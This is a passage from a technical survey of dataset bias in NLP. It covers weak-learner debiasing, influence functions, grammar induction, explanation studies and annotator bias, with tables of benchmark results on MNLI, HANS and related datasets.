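Sanh and colleagues also varied the size of the weak learner from 4.4 million to 41.4 million parameters. Up to a point, a larger weak learner improved the main model on the non-entailed pairs in HANS and made it slightly worse on MNLI. With the largest, the main model learned to label nearly every pair with high word overlap as non-entailed. It scored 97% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS but only 3% on the entailed ones, and its score on MNLI fell to 28%, which is below chance.

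Their explanation is that a larger weak learner confidently gets more examples right, including many that require some real understanding. Those examples contribute almost nothing to training, so most of the remaining training signal comes from examples the weak learner gets wrong.

Clark and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a smaller model alone, froze it and used it to debias a larger one. The results were always poor and sometimes close to random. They then developed mixed capacity ensembles, in which the small and large models train together. The total loss is the loss of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the loss of the small model alone. The second term trains the small model to learn whatever it can, which leaves the rest for the large model to learn.

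The method also discourages the two models from learning the same thing. During training, it repeatedly fits a small classifier to each model's output, so that each model predicts as well as it can on its own, and then multiplies the two predictions. If both models use the same cue, the combination counts it twice. For example, a word that triples the odds of contradiction would seem to multiply them by nine. This makes the combined prediction overconfident, which training can correct by removing the cue from one of the models.

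For MNLI, the small model was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and the large one was BERT-base. The large model's score rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on the MNLI hard subset and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, but fell by one point on the ordinary test. Debiasing with a hand-built hypothesis-only model raised the score on the hard subset to 79.8% but lowered it by more than seven points on the ordinary test.

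The method did better on questions about pictures. The most common answer to "What color is …" is "white" in the training data and "black" in the test data. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.4%, close to the 70.3% of a method that was given the bias in advance. Part of the gain came from using the small model to rule out very unlikely answers, since a question that starts with "How many" does need a number. Without this step, accuracy was 66.1%.

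The large and small models have to differ. When Clark and colleagues used the same model for both, the result was often worse than with no debiasing. The lower layers of BERT also didn't work as the small model for MNLI, possibly because even they can represent too much. Clark and colleagues chose the 0.2 weight using development examples from the challenge sets, so their method did use some information about the biases. They kept the same weight for every task to limit this problem.

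### Other weak learners

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, also used a bag-of-words model as the weak learner. They removed from the main model's representation anything that lay in the same directions as the bag-of-words model's representation, rather than changing the loss. They argue that nobody could balance a dataset for every biased word, such as "also", which makes a model lean toward neutral. But they tested their method only on negation and word overlap. The method also needs a main model that summarizes each sentence in a single vector, so they didn't apply it to models like BERT that compare the two sentences word by word.

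Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, noticed that a model choosing among three labels learns biases more slowly and starts learning the actual task sooner than one answering a yes-or-no question. They therefore replaced the single weak learner with a separate 4-million-parameter model for each label, such as one that only distinguishes contradictions from everything else, and combined these models' predictions for use in PoE.

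The table gives some of their comparisons, in percent. It shows the version of Sanh and colleagues' method that includes the ordinary loss and the version of Utama and colleagues' method that includes annealing.

| Method, with BERT-base | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| PoE, Utama and colleagues | 81.9 | 66.8 | 86.1 | 56.3 |
| PoE, Sanh and colleagues | 83.3 | 67.9 | 88.0 | 46.4 |
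| One weak learner per label, Jeon and colleagues | 82.7 | 72.6 | 86.8 | 58.1 |

On HANS, Jeon and colleagues' model got 93.5% of the entailed pairs right and 51.8% of the non-entailed pairs. Unlike Sanh and colleagues' model trained with PoE alone, it kept most of its accuracy on the entailed pairs, so it probably overcorrected less for the bias.

A weak learner can also guide the writing of new training data. In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one on 2,000 examples and used its confidence in the correct label to score how biased each training example was. They divided the training data into five groups by score and fine-tuned GPT-2 to write examples for a given group. They then used it to write new low-scoring examples, added these to the data and repeated the process five times.

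Training on the enlarged dataset raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.2% to 71.7% and slightly raised its accuracy on MNLI. Generating more data without using the weak learner's bias scores raised HANS accuracy to only 63.1%, so most of the improvement came from the scores.

However, the weak learner consistently gave low scores to pairs in which the premise was the hypothesis with "not" inserted. When GPT-2 had to write examples for the lowest group, it produced many such pairs. They gave the main model a new pattern to exploit, one that tests for negation in the hypothesis wouldn't detect. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the weak learner in each round and by not always asking for the lowest scores. Without these two changes, HANS accuracy was 67.8%.

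### What a weak learner can miss

A weak learner produces a list of suspicious examples but doesn't show what is wrong with them. Someone still has to read the examples to find the bias, as Sanh and colleagues did. Ravuru and Srivastava call model errors "an opaque proxy" for the groups that a bias creates, and they instead use a language model to describe the patterns.

It is also hard to tell whether a weak learner has helped with an unknown bias, because HANS, PAWS and the hard subsets all test for known ones. Clark and colleagues point out that a challenge set may contain other biases from the original data, in which case a model that had stopped using those biases would score lower.

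*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) tried to test a newer debiasing method without the usual cues. It removed from MNLI's training data every entailed pair with high word overlap and every contradiction with a negation in the hypothesis. Ordinary training gave 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS, and the new method gave 65.3% and 71.9%. These gains are large, but the filtered data still had easy cues, because pairs with high overlap were now never entailed and pairs with a negation in the hypothesis were never contradictions. The method may have worked mainly by reducing reliance on these two reversed cues.

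The premise about what models learn first doesn't always hold either. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves a version of it for a two-layer network. Early in training, a misleading feature determines the network's output almost completely if it is much less noisy, relative to its strength, than the feature that matters. This is true even if the latter predicts the label better. So the proof covers clean, consistent cues like the planted digit, but not cues noisier than the feature that matters.

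*Complexity Matters* (2024) gives a counterexample in which the network doesn't learn the shortcut and the real feature in separate phases. Methods that look for the bias early in training can then fail completely. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network that can learn either the XOR function or a simpler shortcut. The shortcut competes with XOR and eventually suppresses it, and this always happens when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible. But the paper notes that nobody has justified in general the assumption behind Just Train Twice, that networks learn the shortcut first. This popular method trains a model briefly and then trains again with more weight on the first model's errors.

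A weak learner can't flag a cue that only a strong model can learn. If the cue is a particular language model's word choice or a pattern across both sentences, TinyBERT may get the examples wrong or be unsure about them. PoE then treats them as hard examples and pushes the main model to learn them, which it may do by using the cue. A stronger weak learner might catch the cue, but Sanh and colleagues' experiment with a 41.4-million-parameter weak learner shows how quickly PoE then starts to remove task signal along with the bias.

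Training data alone can't determine which patterns to remove. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a result that two causal explanations can fit the same training data perfectly but differ on which feature will still work elsewhere. Choosing between them requires outside information, such as the premise that biases are simple.

Alavi's own method, for image classifiers, gets this information by editing the images. It compares the images a classifier gets wrong with those it confidently gets right, has a language model guess which feature differs, and edits that feature to see whether the classifier's score changes. With a ready-made set of exact edits, it beat methods that rely on human labels for the shortcut on two benchmarks. When other models generated the edits, it did worse than with the exact edits but still beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks.

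## Can attribution and influence methods show what the bias is?

A weak learner can flag suspicious examples, but someone still has to work out what they have in common. Feature attribution and influence functions give more specific evidence. Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. An influence function estimates how the prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight.

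*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a made-up tweet, "yo! that's sick", and a classifier that has wrongly learned to link "yo" and "!" with toxicity. Feature attribution may highlight both. An influence function returns training examples, such as the tweet "shut up!". Someone who compares the two tweets might notice the exclamation marks and suspect a shortcut, but the influence function doesn't highlight them.

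### Scoring the words

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Many attribution methods use the gradient, which measures how the model's loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, give a word *t* with embedding *e* the score

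score(*t*) = −∇ₑL · *e*.

L is the loss for the label the model predicted, even if that label is wrong, because the aim is to explain the model's prediction. The score approximates how much the loss would rise if the word's embedding were set to zero. A positive score means the word supported the prediction, and a negative score means it counted against it.

These scores take little compute, but they are less informative when the answer depends on how several words relate. In HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Even a perfect attribution method might therefore highlight the whole input, which wouldn't show that overlap was the problem.

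### Tracing a prediction to the training data

Han and colleagues' influence score for training example *i* is

influence(*i*) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*i*).

- ∇L(test), the test gradient, measures how the loss on the test prediction changes with each of the model's parameters.
- ∇L(*i*), the training gradient, measures the same for the loss on training example *i*.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

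Giving example *i* slightly more weight would move the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(*i*). Multiplying this movement by the test gradient gives the change in the test loss. Han and colleagues reverse the sign so that a positive score means the example supports the prediction. Removing an example with a positive score should make the model less confident in its prediction. For a model with one parameter, the formula is the product of two slopes divided by the curvature.

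The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 12 quadrillion entries for BERT-base and 64 quintillion for a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers therefore estimate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient from small batches of training examples, without building the matrix. Even so, Han and colleagues fine-tuned only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and on only 10,000 training examples. Scoring those examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a single graphics card. If the time grew in proportion to the data, MNLI's full training set of 393,000 pairs would take about six and a half hours per test input.

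The formula's derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of BERT. Han and colleagues added a small correction to the Hessian and checked the scores by retraining. When they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction, BERT's confidence in that prediction fell by an average of 11.6% on NLI. Removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%. So the scores identify groups of examples that influence BERT's predictions, though this check provides little evidence about the score of any one example.

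### Overlap among the influential examples

Han and colleagues' BERT model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager", a pair from HANS. One of the training pairs that most supported this prediction had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". In the training pairs that most opposed the prediction, the premise and hypothesis also shared many words, but the premise did not entail the hypothesis.

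These pairs all have high word overlap, and some also reverse the order of phrases, but none is about managers or secretaries. BERT may therefore have got the right answer from the overlap, without learning how a passive sentence relates to an active one.

To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted the word overlap of every training pair against its influence on a test prediction and fitted a curve:

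overlap = *a* + *b* · influence + *c* · influence².

If *c* is positive, the curve is U-shaped, so the pairs with the most influence in either direction tend to have the most overlap. If *c* is zero, there is no such pattern. They used 30 HANS pairs, one from each subtype, and 50 ordinary pairs from MNLI. They also added "not" to the hypotheses of the entailed HANS pairs and fitted a second curve for negation.

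| Test pairs | *c* for overlap (thousandths) | *c* for negation (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts entailment | 3.28 | not reported |
| HANS, model predicts non-entailment | 3.30 | not reported |
| HANS, entailed | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary MNLI | 0.65 | not reported |

The first two rows are nearly equal, which suggests that BERT responds to overlap even when it predicts non-entailment. Adding "not" weakened the overlap pattern and made training pairs with negation more influential, as one would expect if the two cues compete.

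The pattern was about five times weaker for ordinary MNLI pairs, and Han and colleagues conclude that BERT relies less on overlap for those pairs. But BERT may rely on other shortcuts that they didn't plot. Because someone has to choose a feature before fitting the curve, this part of the method can only test a bias that is already suspected. Han and colleagues also caution that a feature can be common among influential examples even if the model didn't use it.

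Feature attribution and influence functions don't always agree either. Han and colleagues deleted single words from test inputs and checked whether the most influential 0.1% of training examples stayed the same. In sentiment analysis, the list changed most, as they expected, when they deleted the word that most supported the prediction. In NLI, it changed most when they deleted the word that counted most against the prediction, and only 33% of the list stayed the same. They consider influence functions better suited to NLI, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right.

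### Finding words that recur

Reading influential examples one by one is slow, especially when they are long. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore apply feature attribution to the training examples that an influence method retrieves. For the tweet "shut up!", the combined method can highlight "!" as what made it influential. They repeat this over many influential examples and count the top word in each to get a list of words that might be artifacts. To save time, they use influence methods that consider only BERT's last layer, or retrieve training examples whose embeddings are similar to the test example's.

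The first test was whether the methods could recover a known artifact. Some IMDb movie reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which reveals the sentiment. Replacing the ratings in 100 test reviews with an extreme rating of the opposite sentiment changed 38% of the model's predictions, so the model was using the ratings. Feature attribution alone ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words for 64% or 78% of the reviews, depending on the version. The six combined methods did so for 48% to 99%. The z-test, which doesn't use the model, ranked no numbers among the top five words for the dataset, although some were in the top ten.

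The word-overlap test used HANS pairs that the model had wrongly labeled as entailment. A retrieval counted as a success if the top word in the retrieved training pair appeared in both of its sentences. The combined methods succeeded 38–81% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice. The best ones retrieved similar examples instead of estimating influence. A highlighted word that appears in both sentences is a useful hint, but the user still has to infer the overlap rule from it.

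Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used the combined methods to find artifacts that they believe nobody had reported before. In a dataset of offensive tweets, the suspicious words and symbols included "@", "!", "you", "is" and "white". Masking "white" changed 33% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, masking "!" changed 8%, and masking a random word changed 2%. The result for "white" is hard to interpret because "trash" was also on the list, and the two words together form an insult.

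In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the most influential training questions often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" When the researchers changed this to "Is X different from Y?", all of the model's answers should have flipped, but only 23% did. This suggests that the model was ignoring some of the question's meaning. It isn't a dataset bias in the usual sense, because the form of the question doesn't predict "yes" or "no" in BoolQ.

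Nine graduate students then looked for artifacts that the researchers had planted in movie reviews. The artifacts were particular adjectives, first names or pronouns that revealed the label in the training data but not in the test data. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could try out new inputs on the model.

| Explanation | Planted artifacts identified | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
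| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution | 31.6% | 8.2 |
| Both combined | 47.0% | 10.1 |

The combined method helped most, but the students still missed more than half of the artifacts, even though they knew they were looking for particular words. Someone looking for an unknown bias would not know this, and a weak correlation would be harder to notice than a planted word that almost determines the label.

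These methods depend on test examples that show the artifact. Every review in the ratings test contained a rating, and every pair in the overlap test had high overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call finding such examples the biggest challenge for their approach. Collecting them deliberately requires some idea of the bias, although ordinary test errors may include some by chance.

### Patterns that a grammar can describe

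A list of words can't express a rule such as "the hypothesis replaces the subject with its opposite". Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched for such rules by learning a grammar from each dataset's sentences, without using the labels. A grammar is a set of rules for building sentences out of smaller parts.

For sentence pairs, the grammar builds the premise and the hypothesis together. One rule might put "man" in the premise and "woman" in the same place in the hypothesis. Another might put nothing in the premise and "sad" in the hypothesis, which represents adding an adjective. The algorithm finds the most likely structure for each pair, and the researchers rank pieces of these structures by their mutual information with the label:

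I(Z; Y) = Σ p(*z*, *y*) log( p(*z*, *y*) / (p(*z*) p(*y*)) ).

Here Z is 1 if the pair contains the piece and 0 if it doesn't, Y is the label, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The result is zero if the piece's presence is unrelated to the label. Unlike PMI, this measure gives little weight to very rare pieces.

Friedman and colleagues applied this to SNLI, Quora Question Pairs, IMDb and a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. They then trained BERT on about 65,000 SNLI pairs and compared its accuracy when a pattern pointed to the right label with its accuracy when the pattern didn't.

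| Pattern in SNLI | Training pairs | Most common label | BERT, pattern right | BERT, pattern wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verb ("standing", "sitting") | 695 | contradiction, 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Opposite subject ("man", "woman") | 1,235 | contradiction, 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Added adjective ("sad") | 1,945 | neutral, 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Added small word ("to", "for") | 14,478 | neutral, 50.5% | 86.6% | 81.0% |
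| "the" added or replacing "a" | 15,436 | contradiction, 39.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

The last row shows that the method can find common patterns that predict the label only slightly better than chance. BERT's accuracy drops in every row, but less for the weaker patterns. Friedman and colleagues suggest that models may use every available feature to some extent. Accuracy may also drop because the exceptions are harder, since a hypothesis that replaces "man" with "woman" usually does contradict the premise.

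Their edited examples give better evidence. They took pairs that BERT had classified correctly and edited them so that a pattern pointed to the wrong label. In one pair, the premise describes two black dogs on a beach and the hypothesis has the dogs playing with a "white ball". Black dogs can play with a white ball, so this isn't a contradiction. But for 71% of the pairs edited with opposite adjectives, BERT predicted contradiction for at least one edited version. When they added an adjective to the subject in contradiction pairs, BERT predicted neutral at least once for 46% of the pairs. Both rates would be lower if each edit were counted separately.

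The method also found patterns in topics and phrasing. Negative IMDb reviews were almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention the movie's length. The grammar grouped ratings such as "8/10" with letter grades and stars, which a search for numbers would miss. In the Quora data, pairs in which both questions mentioned certain topics, such as New Year's resolutions or the 2016 election, were usually duplicates.

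The computing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling the length of both sentences in a pair makes the calculation take about 64 times as long. Friedman and colleagues left out pairs whose lengths multiplied to 225 or more, such as two 15-word sentences. They kept about 80% of the SNLI pairs and 70% of the Quora pairs.

The grammar also assumes that one structure can describe both sentences. This works fairly well for SNLI, where writers often changed only part of a caption, but would work less well for sentences with very different structures.

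### When users don't know what to look for

The main objection to using explanations to identify a bias is that they mostly help people confirm one they already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class and checked that the trained models relied on it. They then compared the explanations for these models with those for normal models.

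Feature attribution usually highlighted the tag or the stripes when the test image contained them. But it also tended to highlight the tag for normal models that didn't use it. All the attribution methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

They also simulated a user who doesn't know about the artifact by explaining predictions only for images without it. They concluded that the attribution methods would not alert such a user to the tag or the stripes. Their similarity scores are less clear. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which by the researchers' rule of thumb means that the explanations for flawed and normal models were only weakly similar. But a user with only one model can't make that comparison and may not notice anything unusual.

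In a separate study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew about the possible artifacts. The table gives the median ratings for a flawed model.

| Explanation | Participants not told | Participants told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
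| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who knew about the artifacts and saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. These scores measure how much a model relies on a concept the user defines, so they can only test for an artifact someone has thought of. The other explanations may have helped a little. Participants who saw feature attributions but hadn't been told about the artifacts gave a normal model a median rating of 4 and the flawed model a 3.

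Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations can contain evidence that people miss. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models and generated explanations of the models' predictions on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model was flawed, and tested it on models left out of its training.

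The classifier was right 72–100% of the time with feature attribution, 68–89% with influential examples and 57–74% with concept scores, compared with 50% for guessing. It often worked even on images that didn't contain the artifact, where Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a problem.

This shows that the information exists, but not that it can reveal an unknown bias. The classifier learned from many models with the same planted artifact, and nobody would have such a set of models if the artifact were unknown. It also detects only whether a model is flawed, not what the flaw is.

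Both experiments used images. Adebayo and colleagues note that earlier work on text found mixed results, depending on the task and the shortcut. A slight preference for "to" in neutral hypotheses is probably more like the blurred background than the hospital tag, since it wouldn't look suspicious in any one example.

A newer study of text classifiers suggests that attribution helps only a little when someone searches for errors without a particular bias in mind. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested fine-tuned models with up to 500 million parameters. They found the most important word using occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. A language model then removed or softened that word, for example by changing "superb" to "good", and automatic checks rejected edits that seemed unnatural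 or changed the meaning too much.

These edits changed the prediction and passed the checks 4.63% of the time, compared with 3.91% when the method chose words at random. For edits that inserted misleading words, the rates were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and Besenk report that their full method found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler edits. By the same calculation, the language-model edits with randomly chosen words would find about twice as many as the simpler edits, so most of the gain came from better editing.

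### Asking a language model to name the bias

Language models can also do the work of comparing the examples and describing what they share. Du, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, developed such a method and used it on two models with 13 billion parameters:

1. Find pairs of examples that the model represents in nearly the same way, although their correct answers differ.
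2. Keep the pairs where the model gives both examples the same answer and is right about one of them.
3. Extract the parts of the two internal representations that are nearly equal, and group the pairs by these shared parts.
4. Show GPT-4 the pairs in each group and ask it to describe the bias.

Suppose a model has to pick the better of two chatbot answers. In two unrelated cases it picks the first answer, but is correct in only one. If many such pairs fall into the same group, GPT-4 may identify the bias as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Without retraining the model, Du and colleagues then either add a sentence to its prompt saying that the order is irrelevant or give it examples where the bias leads to the wrong answer.

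The method assumes that two examples share a bias if the model represents them similarly even though their correct answers differ. But the model might also represent them similarly because it can't understand the difference between them. To exclude examples the model doesn't understand, Du and colleagues require it to answer at least one of the two correctly. If a task has only two possible answers and the model gives the same one for both examples, it always meets this requirement, because it must be right about one of them.

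In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) used the method to find biases in several training datasets. They then had a language model rewrite examples until each value of a biased feature occurred about equally often with each answer. For instance, the model might add negation words to positive reviews without changing the sentiment. The table compares the scores, in percent, of models fine-tuned on the original and the rewritten data.

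| Model and data | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, original | 84.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 86.3 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, rewritten | 83.8 | 72.3 | 75.2 | 85.7 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2-9B, original | 76.2 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 87.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2-9B, rewritten | 75.7 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 86.5 | 60.5 |

Rewriting the data improved both models on the challenge sets and on SNLI, but slightly lowered performance on MNLI and Quora. For Llama, the gains on HANS and PAWS were also larger than those from a method that needs to know the biases in advance. This is indirect evidence that at least some of the biases were real. The scores don't show how many of GPT-4's descriptions were correct or which ones led to the improvement.

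Sun and colleagues balanced the data only approximately because they think large language models are unlikely to learn slight imbalances. This assumption is risky because approximate balancing could leave weak cues in the data.

*UNMASK*, which writes each proposed pattern as a short program, comes closer to measuring a hit rate because it tests every pattern on the classifier. But the tests show only how many of the proposed patterns the classifier uses. They can't show how many biases the method missed, because nobody has a complete list of the biases in MNLI.

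## Do models learn who wrote the examples?

If a model has learned the habits of the people who wrote its training data, it should do worse on examples by anyone else. Bias from individual writers can therefore be tested for without knowing what it consists of. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran this test on MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Workers wrote the OpenBookQA questions from science facts, while the CommonsenseQA questions link everyday concepts.

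| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by the busiest writer | Share by the busiest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% |

A few people often write most of a dataset because researchers screen workers and then give the good ones most of the writing. The busiest CommonsenseQA writer produced about 1,900 questions. If researchers set aside a random tenth of the dataset for testing, about 190 of that writer's questions end up in the test set and about 1,700 stay in the training set. The test then measures how well a model handles new questions by writers whose other questions it saw in training.

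### How a habit becomes a cue

Suppose Ann and Ben write hypotheses for an NLI dataset. Both write one hypothesis per label for each premise, so knowing who wrote a hypothesis doesn't help guess its label. But Ann tends to use the word "tall" in neutral hypotheses and Ben in contradictions. Ann also ends her sentences with a period, and Ben doesn't.

| Writer | Final period | Neutral hypotheses with "tall" | Contradictions with "tall" |
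|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | 40 | 10 |
| Ben | no | 10 | 40 |
| Total | | 50 | 50 |

"Tall" appears equally often with the two labels, and so do final periods. But a model that answers "neutral" for sentences with "tall" and a final period, and "contradiction" for sentences with "tall" and no final period, is right 80% of the time. It would also get about 80% on a random test set, since Ann and Ben wrote that too. If a third writer, Carla, leaves out periods like Ben but uses "tall" the way Ann does, the same rule is right only 20% of the time on her sentences.

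### Can a model tell the writers apart?

Geva and colleagues first checked whether knowing who wrote an example would help a model. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each dataset twice, once normally and once with the writer's ID number at the start of every example. With the ID, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance (p is about 0.12). The MNLI gain is the smallest but has the strongest statistical support.

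MNLI's writers also wrote one hypothesis per label, so the ID alone is almost no help in predicting the label. The gain must come from combining the ID with the text. BERT may have learned each writer's favorite wording for each label, as in the example with Ann and Ben, or how each writer distinguishes neutral from contradiction.

Models don't normally see the writer's ID, so they would have to recognize the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify who wrote each example, choosing from the five people who had written the most in that dataset and "other". Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers and 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer, but below 0.5 for the MNLI writers. In general, BERT was better at recognizing people who had written more examples.

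### Testing on new writers

For the main test, Geva and colleagues picked five people who had each written only a few examples, removed all their examples from the training data and used them as the test set. They did this with five different groups per dataset. The table compares BERT's accuracy on each group with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Difference in accuracy for each group of new writers, in points |
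|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 |
| MNLI | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 |

The OpenBookQA result is credible because all five groups show a large drop. The CommonsenseQA differences are mostly noise, since each group had written only about 45 to 100 questions and the differences varied by 7 to 11 points between runs.

A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new writers wrote harder questions. When Geva and colleagues held out the writers with the most examples one at a time, accuracy went up for about half of them, probably because some people write easy questions. To separate difficulty from writing habits, they moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If the writer's examples are hard but not distinctive, training on a few of them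 shouldn't help much.

It helped a lot in both question sets, by 10 to 20 points for each of the five busiest writers. On MNLI it made almost no difference, and Geva and colleagues conclude that most of the variation between MNLI writers comes from difficulty. That fits with how poorly BERT recognized them. MNLI's writers do seem to have habits, since the ID helped, but BERT can't make much use of a writer's habits if it can't identify the writer.

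This control isn't perfect, because one person's questions may cover related facts or concepts. The extra examples would then teach BERT about the subject as well as the writer's style.

Geva and colleagues recommend always using different writers for the training and test examples. If a model does worse on the new writers' examples, and a check shows that those examples aren't harder, this is evidence that the model relied on something specific to the old writers, but it doesn't show what. If the model does no worse, this is weaker evidence that it didn't rely on such things, because the new writers may have the same habits as the old ones.

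### Which habits cancel out?

Hiring more people to write examples reduces only the bias that comes from habits they don't share. Gardner and colleagues expect a word's skew to shrink toward zero as the number of writers grows if the writers' preferences are uncorrelated, but not if they are correlated. They call this part of their analysis "not rigorous", but a standard formula for averages gives the same result.

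Suppose *k* people write equally much, a typical word is skewed by *s* percentage points in one person's writing, and the skews of any two people have correlation ρ. The typical skew in the whole dataset is then

*s* · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

The table shows the result for *s* = 10.

| Writers | Skew if habits are uncorrelated | Skew if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
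| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Even a small correlation sets a minimum skew, so increasing the number of writers from 100 to 1,000 barely reduces it. The z-test can also easily detect a 3-point skew in a common word.

When some people write more examples than others, their individual habits cancel out less well, and *k* has to be replaced with 1 divided by the sum of the writers' squared shares. Based on the shares of the five busiest writers, that number is between 8 and 10 for CommonsenseQA, so the habits of its 132 writers cancel out about as well as those of 8 to 10 equally busy writers would.

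Canceling out also fixes only the overall word counts. Ann's and Ben's uses of "tall" cancel out perfectly, but a model that can tell the two writers apart can still exploit each one's habit. Having more writers should help with this too, since the model would have fewer examples from each writer to learn from.

### Patterns that start in the instructions

Some habits are common because they save effort, such as contradicting a caption with "nobody". Other habits come from the researchers.

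Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the example questions in the instructions for 14 datasets with the questions workers then wrote. Most of the datasets are for question answering, and none is for NLI. For each dataset, they manually identified the most common phrase pattern in the instructions and counted how often it appeared in the collected data. On average, the pattern covered 73% of the examples in the instructions and about 60% of the collected data.

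In Quoref, a dataset about what names and pronouns refer to, about 36% of the instruction examples used a variant of "What is the name", and so did almost 60% of the workers' questions. In the part of MC-TACO about how long events last, all the instruction examples used "How long", as did 88% of the collected questions. (There were only three examples, so "all" is less impressive than it sounds.)

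The phrases might just be the natural way to ask such questions. To check, Parmar and colleagues collected questions for Quoref and MC-TACO using instructions without examples, and the patterns became much less common. This comparison is better evidence than the percentages because only the instructions changed.

They then fine-tuned two sizes of the language model T5 and compared each size's F1 scores on test questions with and without the pattern. The table averages only the six datasets on which they tested both sizes. Their published averages for the smaller size also include a seventh dataset, on which they used a model other than T5.

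| Model and training data | Questions with the pattern | Questions without it |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, only questions with the pattern | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| T5-large, only questions with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| T5-base, all training questions | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large, all training questions | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The larger model's performance drops less on unfamiliar phrasings, and with the full training data the gap almost disappears. But questions without the pattern may also be harder for other reasons.

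These patterns differ from most of the biases in NLI, where the instructions usually give one example per label and a phrase that workers copy from an example becomes a cue for that label. In Quoref, "What is the name" doesn't reveal which name is correct. It mainly narrows the range of questions, so a high score is weaker evidence of ability on the broader task.

Splitting the data by writer can't detect bias that comes from the instructions, because every writer read the same ones. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with pictures instead of text, giving them random words to include, and perhaps collecting the training and test data in different ways.

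### When a language model is the writer

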